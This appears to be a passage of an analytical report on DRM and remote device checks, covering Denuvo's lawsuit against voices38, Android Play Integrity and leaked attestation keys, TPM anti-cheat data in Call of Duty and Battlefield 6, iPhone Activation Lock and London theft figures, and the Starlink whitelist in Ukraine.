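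There is also no good evidence of what happened to the three games afterwards. Pirates had already cracked or bypassed them by the time the list reached zero. 2K then added the expiring permits through an update, so pirates could keep playing pirated copies of earlier versions without installing the update or defeating the new check.

None of the three games is among the 26 that Denuvo accused voices38 of cracking in September 2026, or among those later reported cracked, including *Persona 3 Reload*, *Star Wars Outlaws* and *Mortal Kombat 1*. The 14-day check may have been hard to remove, or voices38 may have had little interest in updated versions of games that people could already pirate, particularly basketball games that 2K replaces every year. The crack of another 2K game, *Mafia: The Old Country*, doesn't settle the question, because the April reports did not name it as a game with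 the new permits.

2K released *NBA 2K27* without Denuvo, the first time in several years that its basketball series had gone without the protection, according to PlayGround.ru's *Irdeto теряет клиентов*. 2K's reasons aren't known. The series has popular online modes that already depend on 2K's servers, so the publisher could drop the local lock and still keep people with pirated copies from using much of what its customers want.

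### Denuvo goes to court

On 14 September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California, without knowing who voices38 was. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of the 26 games, so it could not sue for ordinary copyright infringement. Van der Sar explains in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that Denuvo instead sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking digital locks and lets anyone harmed by a violation sue. Denuvo asked for damages and an order covering existing and future games.

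The complaint listed a Discord identity, a Reddit account and seven Steam accounts that Denuvo linked to voices38. A cracker needs a working copy of a game before cracking it, and buying one on Steam leaves payment details, which Denuvo hoped to use to identify the person. The seller's purchase records are another way for a server to affect an owner who has escaped its checks, because they remain after someone has cracked the game.

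Reddit refused to provide information, and the data from Discord and Valve, which runs Steam, has not identified anyone so far. Voices38 had deleted one of the Steam accounts on the day the court approved the requests. Sobiraj (2026), in *Denuvo versus voices38*, reports that Denuvo asked the court in late November for an extension until 15 March to pursue internet providers and a cryptocurrency exchange.

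The lawsuit affected people it had not named. DenuvOwO disbanded in late September, which members of the piracy scene attributed to the case, according to *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026). A forum that had been one of the main sources of the group's releases removed its links to them and banned some of its members. Denuvo's engineers had been promising countermeasures to the bypass since the spring, but the company's lawsuit was apparently what stopped the bypass's most productive users.

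Other people can probably carry on the work, since DenuvOwO built its bypass from widely available open-source tools. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing 'cracks' for 26 games* (2026) reports that voices38 responded to the lawsuit on Reddit with "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal". Voices38 was still releasing cracks in November. The number of crackers had also begun to grow. Notebookcheck reports that over one weekend in early September, voices38 released five cracks and a returning hacker called 0xZeOn released a sixth, for *Far Cry 5*.

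### PlayStation's reported 30-day check

In the same week as the reports about 2K, PlayStation owners posted examples of new digital purchases that seemed to have a 30-day timer. They believed PlayStation 4 and 5 games bought online would become unplayable unless the console contacted Sony every 30 days. Sony had not confirmed this when VGC reported it, and the actual rule was less strict.

The alarm is understandable, since owners could see a date on the licence but not the rule Sony would apply to it. On the first day, a customer may not be able to tell a permit that needs renewing once, shortly after purchase, from one that needs renewing every month. The first is only a nuisance, but the second means the game will stop working after the server shuts down.

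The owner of a jailbroken console could remove the date test, so a recurring check would mainly burden customers who had paid for the game and had not modified their consoles.

### What paying customers lose

Overloaded servers do most harm when a game is new, because most people want to play it then. Buyers of *SimCity* and *Diablo III* had trouble in the first days after release, as did some of Ubisoft's customers in 2010. Players with an expiring permit are less exposed to a short outage, unless the permit runs out while the server is down.

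Travellers have a related problem. VGC pointed out that someone who hasn't played a 2K game for two weeks may be unable to start it on a Steam Deck, a handheld PC, without an internet connection. Even a regular player can be caught out if the game replaces its permit only after the old one expires. Suppose such a player leaves for ten days without internet access, at a random point in the 14-day cycle. The chance that the permit expires before they return is

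10/14 ≈ 71%.

Early renewal, whenever the player is online, would prevent this for anyone who had played the day before.

Buyers of the 2K games also complained because the games could stay offline for months when they bought them, and a later update changed this. Techdirt called the change "flatly anti-consumer" and reported claims that neither the shop page nor the licence agreement properly disclosed it. A company can tighten a server check at any time, so customers can't know when they buy a product how restrictive it will be a year later.

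Denuvo may slow games down too, though the company denies it. Tagliaferri reports a comparison of *Assassin's Creed Mirage* with and without the protection on one powerful PC. The version without it produced 15% more frames per second on average and 76% more in its slowest moments. One person's test on one machine is weak evidence, but it gives some honest buyers a reason to want the pirated version.

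Users lose the most when a company permanently closes its server. Ubisoft did this in March 2024 with *The Crew*, a racing game that needed a connection even for solo play. People who had bought the game couldn't play it until fans released an imitation server in September 2025, about a year and a half later. A less popular game might never have attracted enough volunteers to build one.

Denuvo games face the same risk, though they would stop working more slowly. An activated copy can keep running after the activation server closes, but only until the owner changes the computer. Anyone who installs the game later will be unable to activate it. Under the 14-day permits, even an installed copy would stop within two weeks. Tom's Hardware points out that games with only a hypervisor bypass are still hard to archive, because the protection remains inside them.

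A publisher can prevent this by removing the check before it closes the server. When Adobe switched off activation for its old Creative Suite 2 programs around the start of 2013, it gave customers versions that needed no activation. Several game publishers have removed Denuvo from games after the first sales period, including *Monster Hunter: World* and *Resident Evil Village*. This may save them money, since Denuvo reportedly charges some publishers by the month or for each activation. But removing the check is the publisher's choice, and a bankrupt publisher may have nobody left to make the change.

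## Attestation on phones and in games: field measurements

The hypervisor that got past Denuvo gave each game false information about the computer, and the game had no independent way to check it. Phone makers address this problem with secure hardware that signs a report for a remote server. Some PC games now rely on similar hardware.

### One payment, from request to decision

Suppose a customer tells a banking app to send money, and the bank wants to know whether the phone's software is original. The bank's server sends the app a fresh random challenge *c*. The app asks Android to create a new pair of keys in the phone's secure hardware, which is either a protected part of the main processor or a separate chip. The secure hardware keeps the private key and signs a certificate for the public one. In simplified form, the certificate is

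Sign(*dk*, (*pk*′, *c*, *b*, *u*, *a*)),

where *dk* is the device key, *pk*′ is the new public key, *b* describes how the phone started up, *u* is the date of its last security update and *a* identifies the app. The start-up record *b* includes whose key signed the operating system and whether the bootloader, the program that loads it, was locked against changes.

The app sends the server this certificate and the chain of certificates that connects *dk* to Google's root key. The server verifies every signature, checks the certificates against Google's revocation list, compares *c* with the number it sent, and decides whether *b*, *u* and *a* are acceptable. Google warns developers that an attacker can add a certificate with false values to the end of a genuine chain, so the server should read the values only from the certificate closest to the root that contains them.

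The secure hardware can't check everything. Android supplies *a*, so the server can rely on it only if *b* shows an acceptable operating system. *I-HITL* (2026), a design for having people approve an AI agent's actions on their phones, points out that the hardware receives confirmation that a fingerprint or face check succeeded but no information about what was on the screen.

Google recommends that developers use its Play Integrity service instead of checking certificates themselves. The app sends Google a short fingerprint of the customer's request and receives a signed token, which it forwards to the bank's server. The server then asks Google to verify the token. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) describes a design in which the server accepts the request only if the fingerprint matches, Google recognises the app as an unaltered copy, and the phone passes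 the device check. Google only returns a verdict, and the bank can then refuse the payment, ask for more proof or ignore the verdict.

### From SafetyNet to hardware-backed verdicts

Google's earlier service, SafetyNet, dates from 2017. Google's software on the phone collected evidence and sent it to Google, which returned a signed statement. An owner who controlled the operating system could falsify software-based evidence before it reached Google. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) explains that the app's own server was supposed to create the challenge and check the reply, but some developers also mistakenly put these steps in the app, where an owner could get around them. Google shut SafetyNet down in January 2025.

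Play Integrity became available in February 2022, but at first it used evidence from secure hardware only on some phones. In May 2025 Google made this evidence compulsory for phones running Android 13 or later. Android Developers' *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* gives the requirements and Google's estimates of how many positive verdicts would disappear.

| Verdict | What the phone needs | Estimated fall in positive verdicts |
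|---|---|---|
| Basic | Working key attestation; the owner may have unlocked the bootloader | 0.4% |
| Device | Locked bootloader and a certified manufacturer's operating system | 0.4% |
| Strong | Everything in the device verdict, plus a security update within the past year | 14.5% |

The device verdict, which every app receives by default, hardly changed, because Google was already using hardware evidence on most of these phones. Google didn't estimate how many of the 0.4% were modified and how many were unmodified phones with faulty hardware. Phones on Android 12 or earlier can still pass with weaker evidence, so a modified phone can more easily pass as genuine in an app that accepts those versions.

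### Leaked keys

Once the evidence comes from secure hardware, the owner of a modified phone needs a device key that Google still trusts. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains how some manufacturers have let these keys leak. Many factories loaded a phone's key from a file, which they were supposed to encrypt so that only that phone's secure hardware could open it. Phones also had a test mode that accepted unencrypted files. When a manufacturer or supplier used unencrypted files on phones for sale, anyone who extracted one could copy the key to other phones.

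Google can revoke a leaked key, but this also affects honest owners because manufacturers gave the same key to a large group of phones. A unique permanent key would have let apps track each phone. If 100,000 unmodified phones share a key that 50 people have copied to modified phones, revoking it stops those 50 people but also makes the 100,000 unmodified phones fail the check. Google considers the number of affected phones before revoking a key. According to Android Developers, it can also give unmodified phones temporary verdicts based on other evidence.

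Owners of modified phones look for another leaked key when Google revokes the one they were using. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that traded keys often last from a few days to a couple of weeks, and warns that some sellers offer keys that Google has already revoked. If a key works for *L* days and finding the next one takes *G* days, a modified phone passes the check for

*L* / (*L* + *G*)

of the time. With *L* = 10 and *G* = 4, that is 71%. Cutting *L* to 3 days would reduce it to 43%. These values are only illustrative, and no study has measured either one. But the formula shows why revocation alone can't end the problem while new keys keep leaking.

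A-SIT Plus thinks leaked keys have surprisingly little effect on the security of most services. A criminal who wants to steal from thousands of bank customers would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys, and phishing is cheaper. The keys are most useful to people who have modified their own phones and want to use apps that would otherwise block them. The owner of a restricted AI chip would have a similar motive.

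A service can also limit the damage from a leaked key by recognizing each customer's phone. GrapheneOS, a project that makes a privacy-focused version of Android, describes how an app can record a key from the phone's secure hardware at first contact and require the same key afterwards. Someone with a leaked key then can't impersonate that phone. This doesn't help if the first contact was faked.

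### Keys issued to each phone

Google's longer-term answer is remote key provisioning, which it introduced with Android 12. The secure hardware generates a private key that never leaves the phone, and the manufacturer gives Google only the matching public key, so the factory no longer has a file containing a secret that could leak. The phone later contacts Google and receives short-lived certificates for new attestation keys.

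These certificates resemble expiring permits, except that the server checks the date instead of the phone, so even an owner who fully controls the phone can't skip the check. A phone that stays offline long enough will need a new certificate, but its owner needs attestation only when using an online service.

In February 2026 Google began issuing certificates under a new root key. By 10 April, phones with remotely issued keys were using only the new root. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* confirms the switch and warns that any server without the new root will reject these phones, which include most modern ones. A company that forgot to update its server would have locked out honest customers with new phones while still accepting older ones.

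The new root did not cancel the leaked keys. Older phones can't switch to it, so servers have to keep accepting the old root, and a leaked factory key still works under that root unless it has been revoked. A bank could accept only remotely issued keys for large payments, but it would then have to refuse those payments from customers with older phones.

Google says key leaks affect only the older factory keys. This claim describes the design, and neither Google's guide nor Bayton's page reports how many modified phones passed the check before and after April. The supply of usable leaked keys should shrink as people replace old phones, though nobody has shown how fast. An attacker could also extract a key from a phone's secure hardware, as researchers have done with server processors, but Google could then revoke that phone's key without affecting other phones.

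### Which apps use attestation

MacDonald and Herwig downloaded 125,421 Android apps in April 2025 and searched them for text that SafetyNet or Play Integrity leaves in an app's code. About 90% had no such text. The figure was 86.7% for apps with at least a million downloads, 89.7% for banking apps and 95.0% for games.

Of the 1,326 banking apps with any attestation code, 1,005 had code only for SafetyNet, which Google had shut down three months earlier. MacDonald and Herwig infer that these apps either didn't use SafetyNet for anything essential or let customers in when it didn't respond. Browsers also chose the second approach, called soft-fail, for revocation checks.

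The researchers then decompiled the 7,334 apps that seemed to contain Play Integrity, turning them back into readable code, and found code that used the service in 6,281 of them. An app can contain its developer's own code and code from third-party packages, which are ready-made components from other companies.

| Where the 6,281 apps used Play Integrity | Apps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the developer's own code | 142 | 2% |
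| Only in third-party packages | 1,721 | 27% |
| In both | 4,418 | 70% |

The paper concludes that most attestation comes from third-party packages, which used Play Integrity in 98% of these apps. The paper's counts don't support the stronger claim in its introduction that most references are *solely* in third-party packages. The most common package was Google's own Firebase Authentication, which handles sign-ins. Often a package uses attestation mainly to protect its supplier's servers, so the app's developer may not have chosen attestation.

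Few developers do the certificate checks themselves. *KeyDroid* (2025), a study of how Android apps store keys, found that apps requested an attestation certificate for only 0.98% of the keys they created. This was still an increase from January 2021, when a search of 112,886 apps found just five that used key attestation.

Adoption counts like these can't measure how often attestation stops anyone. MacDonald and Herwig examined code without running it, so they couldn't see whether a bank's server refuses a phone that fails or merely records the result. They identified banking apps by looking for the word "bank" in each app's internal name. A manual check found that 96.6% of a sample were banking apps, but it didn't measure how many banks the search missed. Their count also gives an abandoned app the same weight as one with millions of users, and they collected the apps a month before Google's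 2025 change.

### Google's claim of 80% less unauthorised use

Google's *Making the Play Integrity API faster, more resilient, and more private* (Elliott, 2024) reported that apps using Play Integrity features had seen 80% less unauthorised usage on average than other apps. Android Developers' *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* repeated the figure in November 2025. Neither post explains how Google measured it or which apps it compared.

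The comparison is between two groups of apps, so it doesn't show that adopting Play Integrity cuts an app's unauthorised use by 80%. Developers who use the service tend to take other precautions too. In MacDonald and Herwig's sample, 86.0% of banking apps that used Play Integrity also checked for signs that the owner had taken full control of the phone, compared with 51.6% of other banking apps. Suppose unauthorised use is 10% in apps without Play Integrity and 2% in apps with it. If the second group's other precautions alone would have reduced the rate to 4%, Play Integrity only halved it, from 4% to 2%.

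"Unauthorized usage" could also mean something other than use on modified phones. The second post's heading "Unauthorized access" covers whether someone installed or paid for an app through Google Play. If the 80% figure is based on the same meaning, it mostly measures use of unofficial copies of apps.

### Attestation in online games

A PC's security chip, the TPM, does a similar job to a phone's secure hardware. A game can check the TPM's report on the PC itself, where a cheater may be able to change the result, or have a server check the report.

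Activision used a server to check players' PCs in *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, released in November 2025. Activision's *Ready for Launch* (2025) argued that this was stronger than the local checks in most games. The game also required Secure Boot, the PC's version of the start-up signature checks described earlier. GamesBeat's *Activision updates anti-cheat protection Ricochet for Call of Duty* reported the company's claim that cheaters could not bypass or spoof the protections. But in February 2026 Activision added a stronger check through Microsoft's servers for ranked matches, to counter "attempts to bypass system-level protections" (*RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update*, 2026).

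Since June 2026, players whose PCs fail the check can play only two game modes, in a separate pool. If one member of a group fails, the whole group fails. Some honest players fail because certain versions of the chipmaker AMD's TPM software cause errors. Activision acknowledged in September 2025 that some motherboard makers hadn't yet released a fix. The separate pool is less harsh than a ban, but it puts these honest players in matches with the cheaters the check caught.

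Activision says the "vast majority" of matches have had no cheaters but gives no rate. GamesRadar+ reported more than 263,000 *Call of Duty* bans in a year that had not yet ended. Either better detection or more cheating can increase bans, so the number doesn't show whether attestation worked.

Electronic Arts (EA) publishes more useful figures for *Battlefield 6*. Its "match infection rate" is the share of matches affected by at least one suspected cheater. *Battlefield 6 Developers Share Anticheat Measures, Data, and More* (Alva, 2025) put the rate at about 2% in the week after the game's October 2025 launch. In July 2026, EA stopped counting very good players whom others had reported but who showed no other sign of cheating.

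| Date in 2026 | Match infection rate | Method | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 2.5% rising to 3.3% | Old | A fairly stable period |
| 11 May | 5.61% | Old | The day before EA turned on new protections |
| 19 May | 3.14% | Old | Most cheat makers began faking TPM compliance |
| End of June | 6.59% (4.62% by the new method) | Both | TPM warnings, but no enforcement |
| 13–15 July | 5.74% | New | Still no enforcement |
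| 25 August | 2.89% | New | Six days before enforcement |
| 31 August | 3.24% | New | EA began enforcing TPM standards |

In May the rate fell by 44% in eight days. Then, according to EA, most cheat developers switched to "spoofing or emulating TPM compliance", which got them past some of the new protections. The rate rose again, although EA later found that false reports about skilled players accounted for part of the increase.

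The cheat makers may only have beaten a loosely enforced TPM check. EA admitted in its 28 August update, *Battlefield 6* (2026), that it had relaxed its TPM standards and that cheaters had taken advantage. EA had been working with manufacturers on faults in honest players' PCs. It delayed enforcement so that most of these paying customers could fix the faults before being shut out, but accepting their PCs in the meantime let cheaters in.

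A rough calculation suggests how many honest players this involved. If a share *q* of players cheat and the game places them at random in 64-player matches, a 5% match infection rate means that

1 − (1 − *q*)⁶⁴ = 0.05,

which gives *q* ≈ 0.08%, or about one player in 1,250. EA expected its TPM warning to reach about 1% of active players. Even if every cheater received it, more than nine in ten of the people who did would be honest. In 24-player matches *q* would be about 0.21%, and nearly four in five would still be honest.

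The August figures don't show that enforcement reduced cheating, because the rate fell before enforcement began. *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the rate was rising again by the end of the month. In September, the first full month of enforcement, EA blocked 439,945 attempts to cheat or tamper with the game (Kicevski, *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September*, 2026). That was 58% more than the 277,649 in July, but counts of blocked attempts are ambiguous in the same way as counts of bans, and they leave out any cheats that EA didn't detect.

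TPM checks can't detect cheating that happens outside the PC's start-up software. Some *Call of Duty* players use Cronus Zen or XIM Matrix, devices that alter the signals from a controller to steady the player's aim. The PC can be unmodified and pass every check. Activision therefore looks for inputs that no human could produce. It says nearly two-thirds of players who received temporary bans for using these devices came back without them.

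### Honest users of other operating systems

GrapheneOS users can fail an attestation check without trying to deceive anyone. Their phones pass Play Integrity's basic check but don't get the device verdict that many apps require, because Google has not certified the operating system. The GrapheneOS project accuses Google of using these checks to keep out competitors (Keverenge, 2026, *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*). About 35% of GrapheneOS users are in North America, where they have few ways besides Google Wallet to pay by tapping a phone.

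Google replies that Play Integrity doesn't block anyone, because each developer decides what to do with a verdict. This is true, but Google decides which operating systems can get the device verdict.

GrapheneOS argues that developers have a good alternative in the phone's own attestation certificate. The certificate identifies the key that signed the phone's operating system, even if Google hasn't certified that system. A bank could add GrapheneOS's published keys to its list of accepted systems and still refuse a phone with an altered copy. But the bank would have to maintain that list, add new phone models and keep up with changes like the one in April 2026, all of which Google otherwise handles. A small bank with few GrapheneOS customers may not think this is worth the trouble.

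Companies also give security reasons, as the finance app Revolut did in August 2026 after some GrapheneOS users had trouble logging in. *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* (Horne, 2026) reports the project's response that Revolut still supported Android 9, released in 2018. Google's figures give this argument some support. Strong verdicts fell by about 14.5% when Google began requiring a security update within the past year, so many certified phones evidently hadn't had one. Those phones still get the device verdict, while a fully updated GrapheneOS phone does not.

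*Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026), from the privacy site anoni.net, collects user reports that an October update made the app intermittently block payments through Wero, a European payment system, on phones without Google's certification. The app still opened and showed account balances. The site's Chinese version, *荷蘭 ASN Bank 的 Wero 付款與 Play Integrity 檢查* (2026), relays an explanation, which users attributed to Wero's operator, that key attestation proves where a phone stores a key but not that the app and operating system are intact.

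That explanation is mostly wrong about the operating system, since the certificate records how the phone started up and whose key signed its software. It is more convincing for attacks after start-up, which the certificate may not reveal. Play Integrity can also report known malware or apps that can control the screen, but developers have to request these extra signals.

Users reported that Wero payments worked on GrapheneOS through two other banks, Triodos and N26, so the payment system itself doesn't seem to require the block. ASN told customers it was looking into support for other operating systems but couldn't promise anything. Nobody has published how many honest customers such checks turn away, or how much fraud they prevent.

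## Stolen and diverted equipment: what remote locks changed

The people who got around the restrictions described so far had mostly bought their own devices and wanted to use them, whereas a thief usually wants to sell. A maker can therefore discourage theft by making a stolen device worth much less to the next buyer, without controlling everything the device does. Smugglers who divert equipment to a banned buyer are harder to discourage, because that buyer may want the device badly and pay well for it.

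### How Activation Lock works

A thief who doesn't know an iPhone's passcode has to erase the phone before anyone else can use it. Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013 so that erasing a stolen phone would no longer make it usable. Apple's *Activation Lock security* explains that an erased phone contacts an Apple server during setup to get an activation certificate. If the lock is on, the phone asks for the account details of the person who turned it on, and setup can't continue without a valid certificate.

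An erased iPhone therefore can't get past setup if the activation server doesn't answer, so keeping it offline doesn't help a thief. Browser makers mostly avoided hard-fail checks like this one, but a phone needs activation only after somebody has erased it, so a server outage would inconvenience few honest owners. The lock's weak point is that the phone's own software enforces the server's decision.

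The lock turns on automatically with Find My, Apple's tracking service. More than 90% of British users have Find My enabled, according to Apple's *Written Evidence* (2025) to a parliamentary committee on phone theft. Wide coverage matters because a thief can't tell from a distance which phones have the lock.

### Thefts in New York, San Francisco and London

Officials published two rounds of figures after the lock was introduced. MacTrast reported the first in June 2014, and AppleInsider's *Apple's Activation Lock drives iPhone thefts down 40% in San Francisco* and WNYC's *Robbers Are Grabbing Fewer Smartphones* reported the second.

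| City | First figures, June 2014 | Later figures, to about September 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | iPhone robberies down 19%, grand larcenies of iPhones down 29% | iPhone thefts down 25%, all phone robberies down 16% |
| San Francisco | iPhone robberies down 38% | iPhone thefts down 40% |
| London | Down 24% | All smartphone thefts down 50% |

The officials who publicised these figures had campaigned for such locks. The Mayor of London's *Boris Johnson Joins International “Secure Our Smartphones” Initiative* (2013) announced that Johnson was joining New York's attorney general and San Francisco's district attorney in pressing the industry to act. The counts came from the police, but the campaigners had reason to credit the locks rather than better policing or a general fall in street crime.

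San Francisco offers the best test of those other explanations. According to Elmer-DeWitt (2014), the city's police recorded a 38% fall in thefts of Apple devices and a 12% rise for Samsung. More police on the streets should have protected both brands. Dividing one change by the other gives

0.62 / 1.12 ≈ 0.55,

so Apple thefts fell by about 45% relative to Samsung thefts.

That comparison would exaggerate the lock's effect if thieves had switched brands. But Elmer-DeWitt noted that the city's thieves still overwhelmingly favored Apple, so the 12% increase for Samsung applied to a much smaller number. If thieves had taken 1,000 iPhones and 200 Samsung phones the year before (invented figures), they would now have taken 380 fewer iPhones and only 24 more Samsungs. Changes in how many people owned each brand could also have affected the result, though probably not by this much in one year.

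New York's figures are less clear. If iPhones made up a share *w* of all phone robberies and robberies of other phones changed by *g* percent, then

−25*w* + *g*(1 − *w*) = −16.

Robberies of other phones stayed level only if *w*, the iPhone share of the total, was 64%. If iPhones were half of the total, robberies of other phones fell by 7%, and something besides Apple's lock must have contributed. London's 50% fall covers all smartphones, so it can't be used to compare locked iPhones with other phones.

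The lock didn't end phone theft, whatever it achieved in its first year. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, told British MPs that thieves took about 64,000 phones in the city in 2023 and 80,000 in 2024. About 80% of the phones reported stolen were iPhones. iPhone owners may be more likely to report a theft because their phones cost more, but thieves plainly still wanted iPhones, nearly all of which had the lock.

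### Why thieves still wanted locked phones

A stolen phone sold on London's streets for £300 to £400, according to the same evidence, when a new one cost perhaps £1,000 to £1,300. Suppose *r* is the chance that a criminal gang can get a phone working again, *W* is the price of a working phone and *P* is what its parts would bring. Ignoring costs, the phone is worth

*V* = *rW* + (1 − *r*)*P*.

If *W* were £700 and *P* were £150 (both figures are invented), cutting *r* from 60% to 10% would reduce the phone's value from £480 to £205. Even a perfect lock would reduce it only to £150.

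In its evidence, Apple acknowledged that a phone's parts can sometimes be worth more than the whole device, and that genuine electronics sell for the most because they are hard to counterfeit. In October 2024, Apple extended Activation Lock to spare parts. During a repair, the phone now shows the customer a warning if a supported part came from a locked device. The part still works in another iPhone of the same model, but Apple won't pair it with that phone, so some features are impaired. This lowers *P*, but not to zero, and a repair shop that ignores the warning may still buy the part.

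Thieves can also get the phone's owner to remove the lock. Apple described victims receiving fake requests for their account details, or aggressive messages telling them to remove the phone from their account. The server receives the same removal request whether the owner is selling an old phone or giving in to a threat. By October 2026, early police data suggested these methods were becoming more common as phone security improved, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026).

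Apple's Stolen Device Protection, introduced in 2024, is designed to stop thieves who have watched the owner enter the passcode. It requires a face or fingerprint scan before someone can change the account password, then an hour's wait and another scan if the phone is away from its usual places. This gives the owner time to mark the phone as lost. It can't stop the owner from handing over account details later. Over 55% of eligible British devices had it turned on by June 2025.

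Some criminals had software that could reset stolen iPhones for sale abroad as new, according to The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026). Ordinary erasing is not supposed to remove Activation Lock, so this software must have defeated either the phone's enforcement of the lock or some part of its exchange with Apple. The software helps explain the Metropolitan Police's account, in *Met warns tech firms to act now on phone theft*, of phones being reactivated abroad within days and sometimes selling for more than their new price in Britain.

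Phone makers told the committee that thieves were mainly selling phones for parts. The Independent reported in October 2025 that the MPs doubted this, because police figures showed that 78% of stolen phones later reconnected. The police had given Apple and Google about 4,000 phone identity numbers, and the companies had reported where those phones appeared online. But a phone can reconnect without being usable, because a locked iPhone has to contact Apple before Apple can refuse to activate it. Other phones may have been resold whole, but the counts don't show how many.

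### Network blacklists

Mobile networks can also refuse to connect a phone if its IMEI, the serial number of its modem, is on a list of stolen phones. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, links companies that share such lists.

Police told the committee that blocking stolen phones by IMEI works fairly well in Britain, but that the GSMA's arrangement covers only about 10% of the world's operators, with poor coverage in Africa, the Middle East and much of the Far East. About 75% of phones stolen in London leave the country. In the police sample, 28% went to Algeria and another 28% to China or Hong Kong. Some phones also have several modems and therefore several IMEIs, so blocking one IMEI leaves the others usable.

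The blacklist and Activation Lock are both server checks. A phone that one operator refuses can join another operator's network, but an erased iPhone has to contact Apple wherever it is. Exporting a phone therefore defeats the blacklist without any technical work. It doesn't remove Activation Lock, though the phone may reach someone who can remove it.

The police therefore wanted phone makers to refuse service to any IMEI that an owner had reported stolen. Apple and Google objected, according to the BBC's *Apple and Google clash with police and MPs over phone thefts*. Apple cited privacy and security concerns but said it was considering how to block the phones. One risk is that anyone who could make a convincing false report could disable someone else's phone worldwide. Mobile UK, which represents British networks, called blocking stolen phones abroad a "necessary step", according to the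 BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*.

### Apple's 2026 change and the fall in London thefts

In June 2026 the police and Apple announced that they were sharing the identity numbers of stolen phones and that Apple had made a worldwide security change. The News International reported that Apple had identified and blocked the illicit reset software, and that criminals had failed to reset the vast majority of phones stolen in London in the preceding weeks. The Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* made a weaker claim, that "a significant number" of phones in a recent sample had not been reactivated. The force didn't publish the sample size.

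Phone thefts and phone robberies in London had fallen by 18% in the year to May 2026, but the timing and location of the fall suggest that policing caused much of it. Offences had already dropped by 12% between 2024 and 2025, before Apple's change. From January to May 2026 they fell by 6,700, or 20.6%, compared with the same months of 2025. Westminster, where police had concentrated their effort, accounted for 4,500 of those, a fall of 45.8%. These figures imply about 32,500 offences across London in the earlier period and 9,800 in Westminster, so the rest of London saw a fall of

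2,200 / 22,700 ≈ 10%.

A worldwide change to iPhones should have helped every borough. Thieves in Westminster may have targeted iPhones more than thieves elsewhere, but that could hardly explain such a large difference. Vehicle crime, which phone locks don't affect, also fell by 13.9% in London in the year to March 2026.

The decline didn't speed up over the summer. The police counted 39,793 offences from January to August, down from 49,136 a year earlier. Subtracting the earlier months leaves a fall of roughly 16% for June to August. This doesn't prove that Apple's change failed, because thieves and exporters may need months to learn that fewer phones can be reactivated, and gangs can still sell the parts. Around the time of the announcement, Hello Rayo's *Met team up with Apple and launch special operation* reported Snapchat adverts offering children up to £380 for a stolen iPhone, plus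 a £100 bonus for stealing ten, so the advertisers still expected to make money from the phones.

### Starlink terminals in Ukraine

A phone that never connects again can still be worth money for its screen or camera. But a terminal for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, has almost no use without the service. Its antenna is built to communicate with SpaceX's satellites, and it does nothing offline that a soldier would want. An owner who took full control of its software would still need the satellites to accept its connection. The terminal's spare parts are useful mainly in other terminals, which need the service too. In the owner's-choice model, the server can withhold nearly all of the device's value.

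Both armies in the war in Ukraine have used Starlink. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said Russian troops had obtained terminals through smuggling, according to УНН's *Маск объяснил, как россияне могли получить Starlink для войны против Украины* (2026). SpaceX could not switch off service near the front without also cutting off the Ukrainians there.

In early 2026 Ukraine and SpaceX began using a list of approved Starlink terminals. The Ukrainian defence ministry announced that the first terminals on the list were working and the Russian ones were blocked, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Внесені в «білий список» Starlink працюють, а термінали росіян*.

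A blacklist, the method used for stolen phones, blocks a device only after the victim or the police report it. With the approved list, a smuggled terminal gets no service unless someone has vouched for it. But legitimate users have to register and may lose service while they wait. The ministry was still verifying terminals when it announced the first results.

The list also doesn't show who is holding a terminal. Russian troops who capture an approved one can use it until Ukraine notices and removes it from the list. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the list was updated once a day, so a terminal reported at a random time would work for another 12 hours on average. Ukrainian officials also warned that Russians were pressing relatives of prisoners of war to register terminals for Russian use. iPhone owners have faced similar pressure, because people who can't defeat the server check turn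 to someone who is able to register or unlock the device.

The evidence for the list's military effect is much weaker than the theft statistics. In February 2026 Russian military bloggers complained of lost communications, and the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, linked Ukrainian advances that month to the block. But Russia had begun slowing Telegram, a messaging app its own troops relied on, at about the same time. Nobody has published a count of Russian terminals before and after the list, and both sides have reasons to misreport how well their communications work. Many diverted terminals probably stopped working, but the evidence doesn't show that this won any particular battle.

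In October 2026 the same kind of control affected Ukraine's own terminals. During a dispute between presidents Trump and Zelensky, Ukrainian drones began losing their connections at speeds above 160 kilometres per hour, and several operations failed. The limit fell to between 60 and 80 the next day and rose again the day after, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reported that SpaceX had imposed the restrictions without warning at the White House's request. Approved users had met all the list's requirements, but their service still depended on decisions in Washington.

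Someone who can't break such a control can look for another supplier. Meduza argued that Ukrainian commanders should consider a replacement for Starlink. Russia is building its own satellite network, Rassvet. Katola (2026) reported in *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off* that Ukraine had named 49 Russian and Belarusian firms involved. Building a network is an extremely expensive way to escape a server check, but a government at war may be willing to pay.

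### Machine tools that stop when moved

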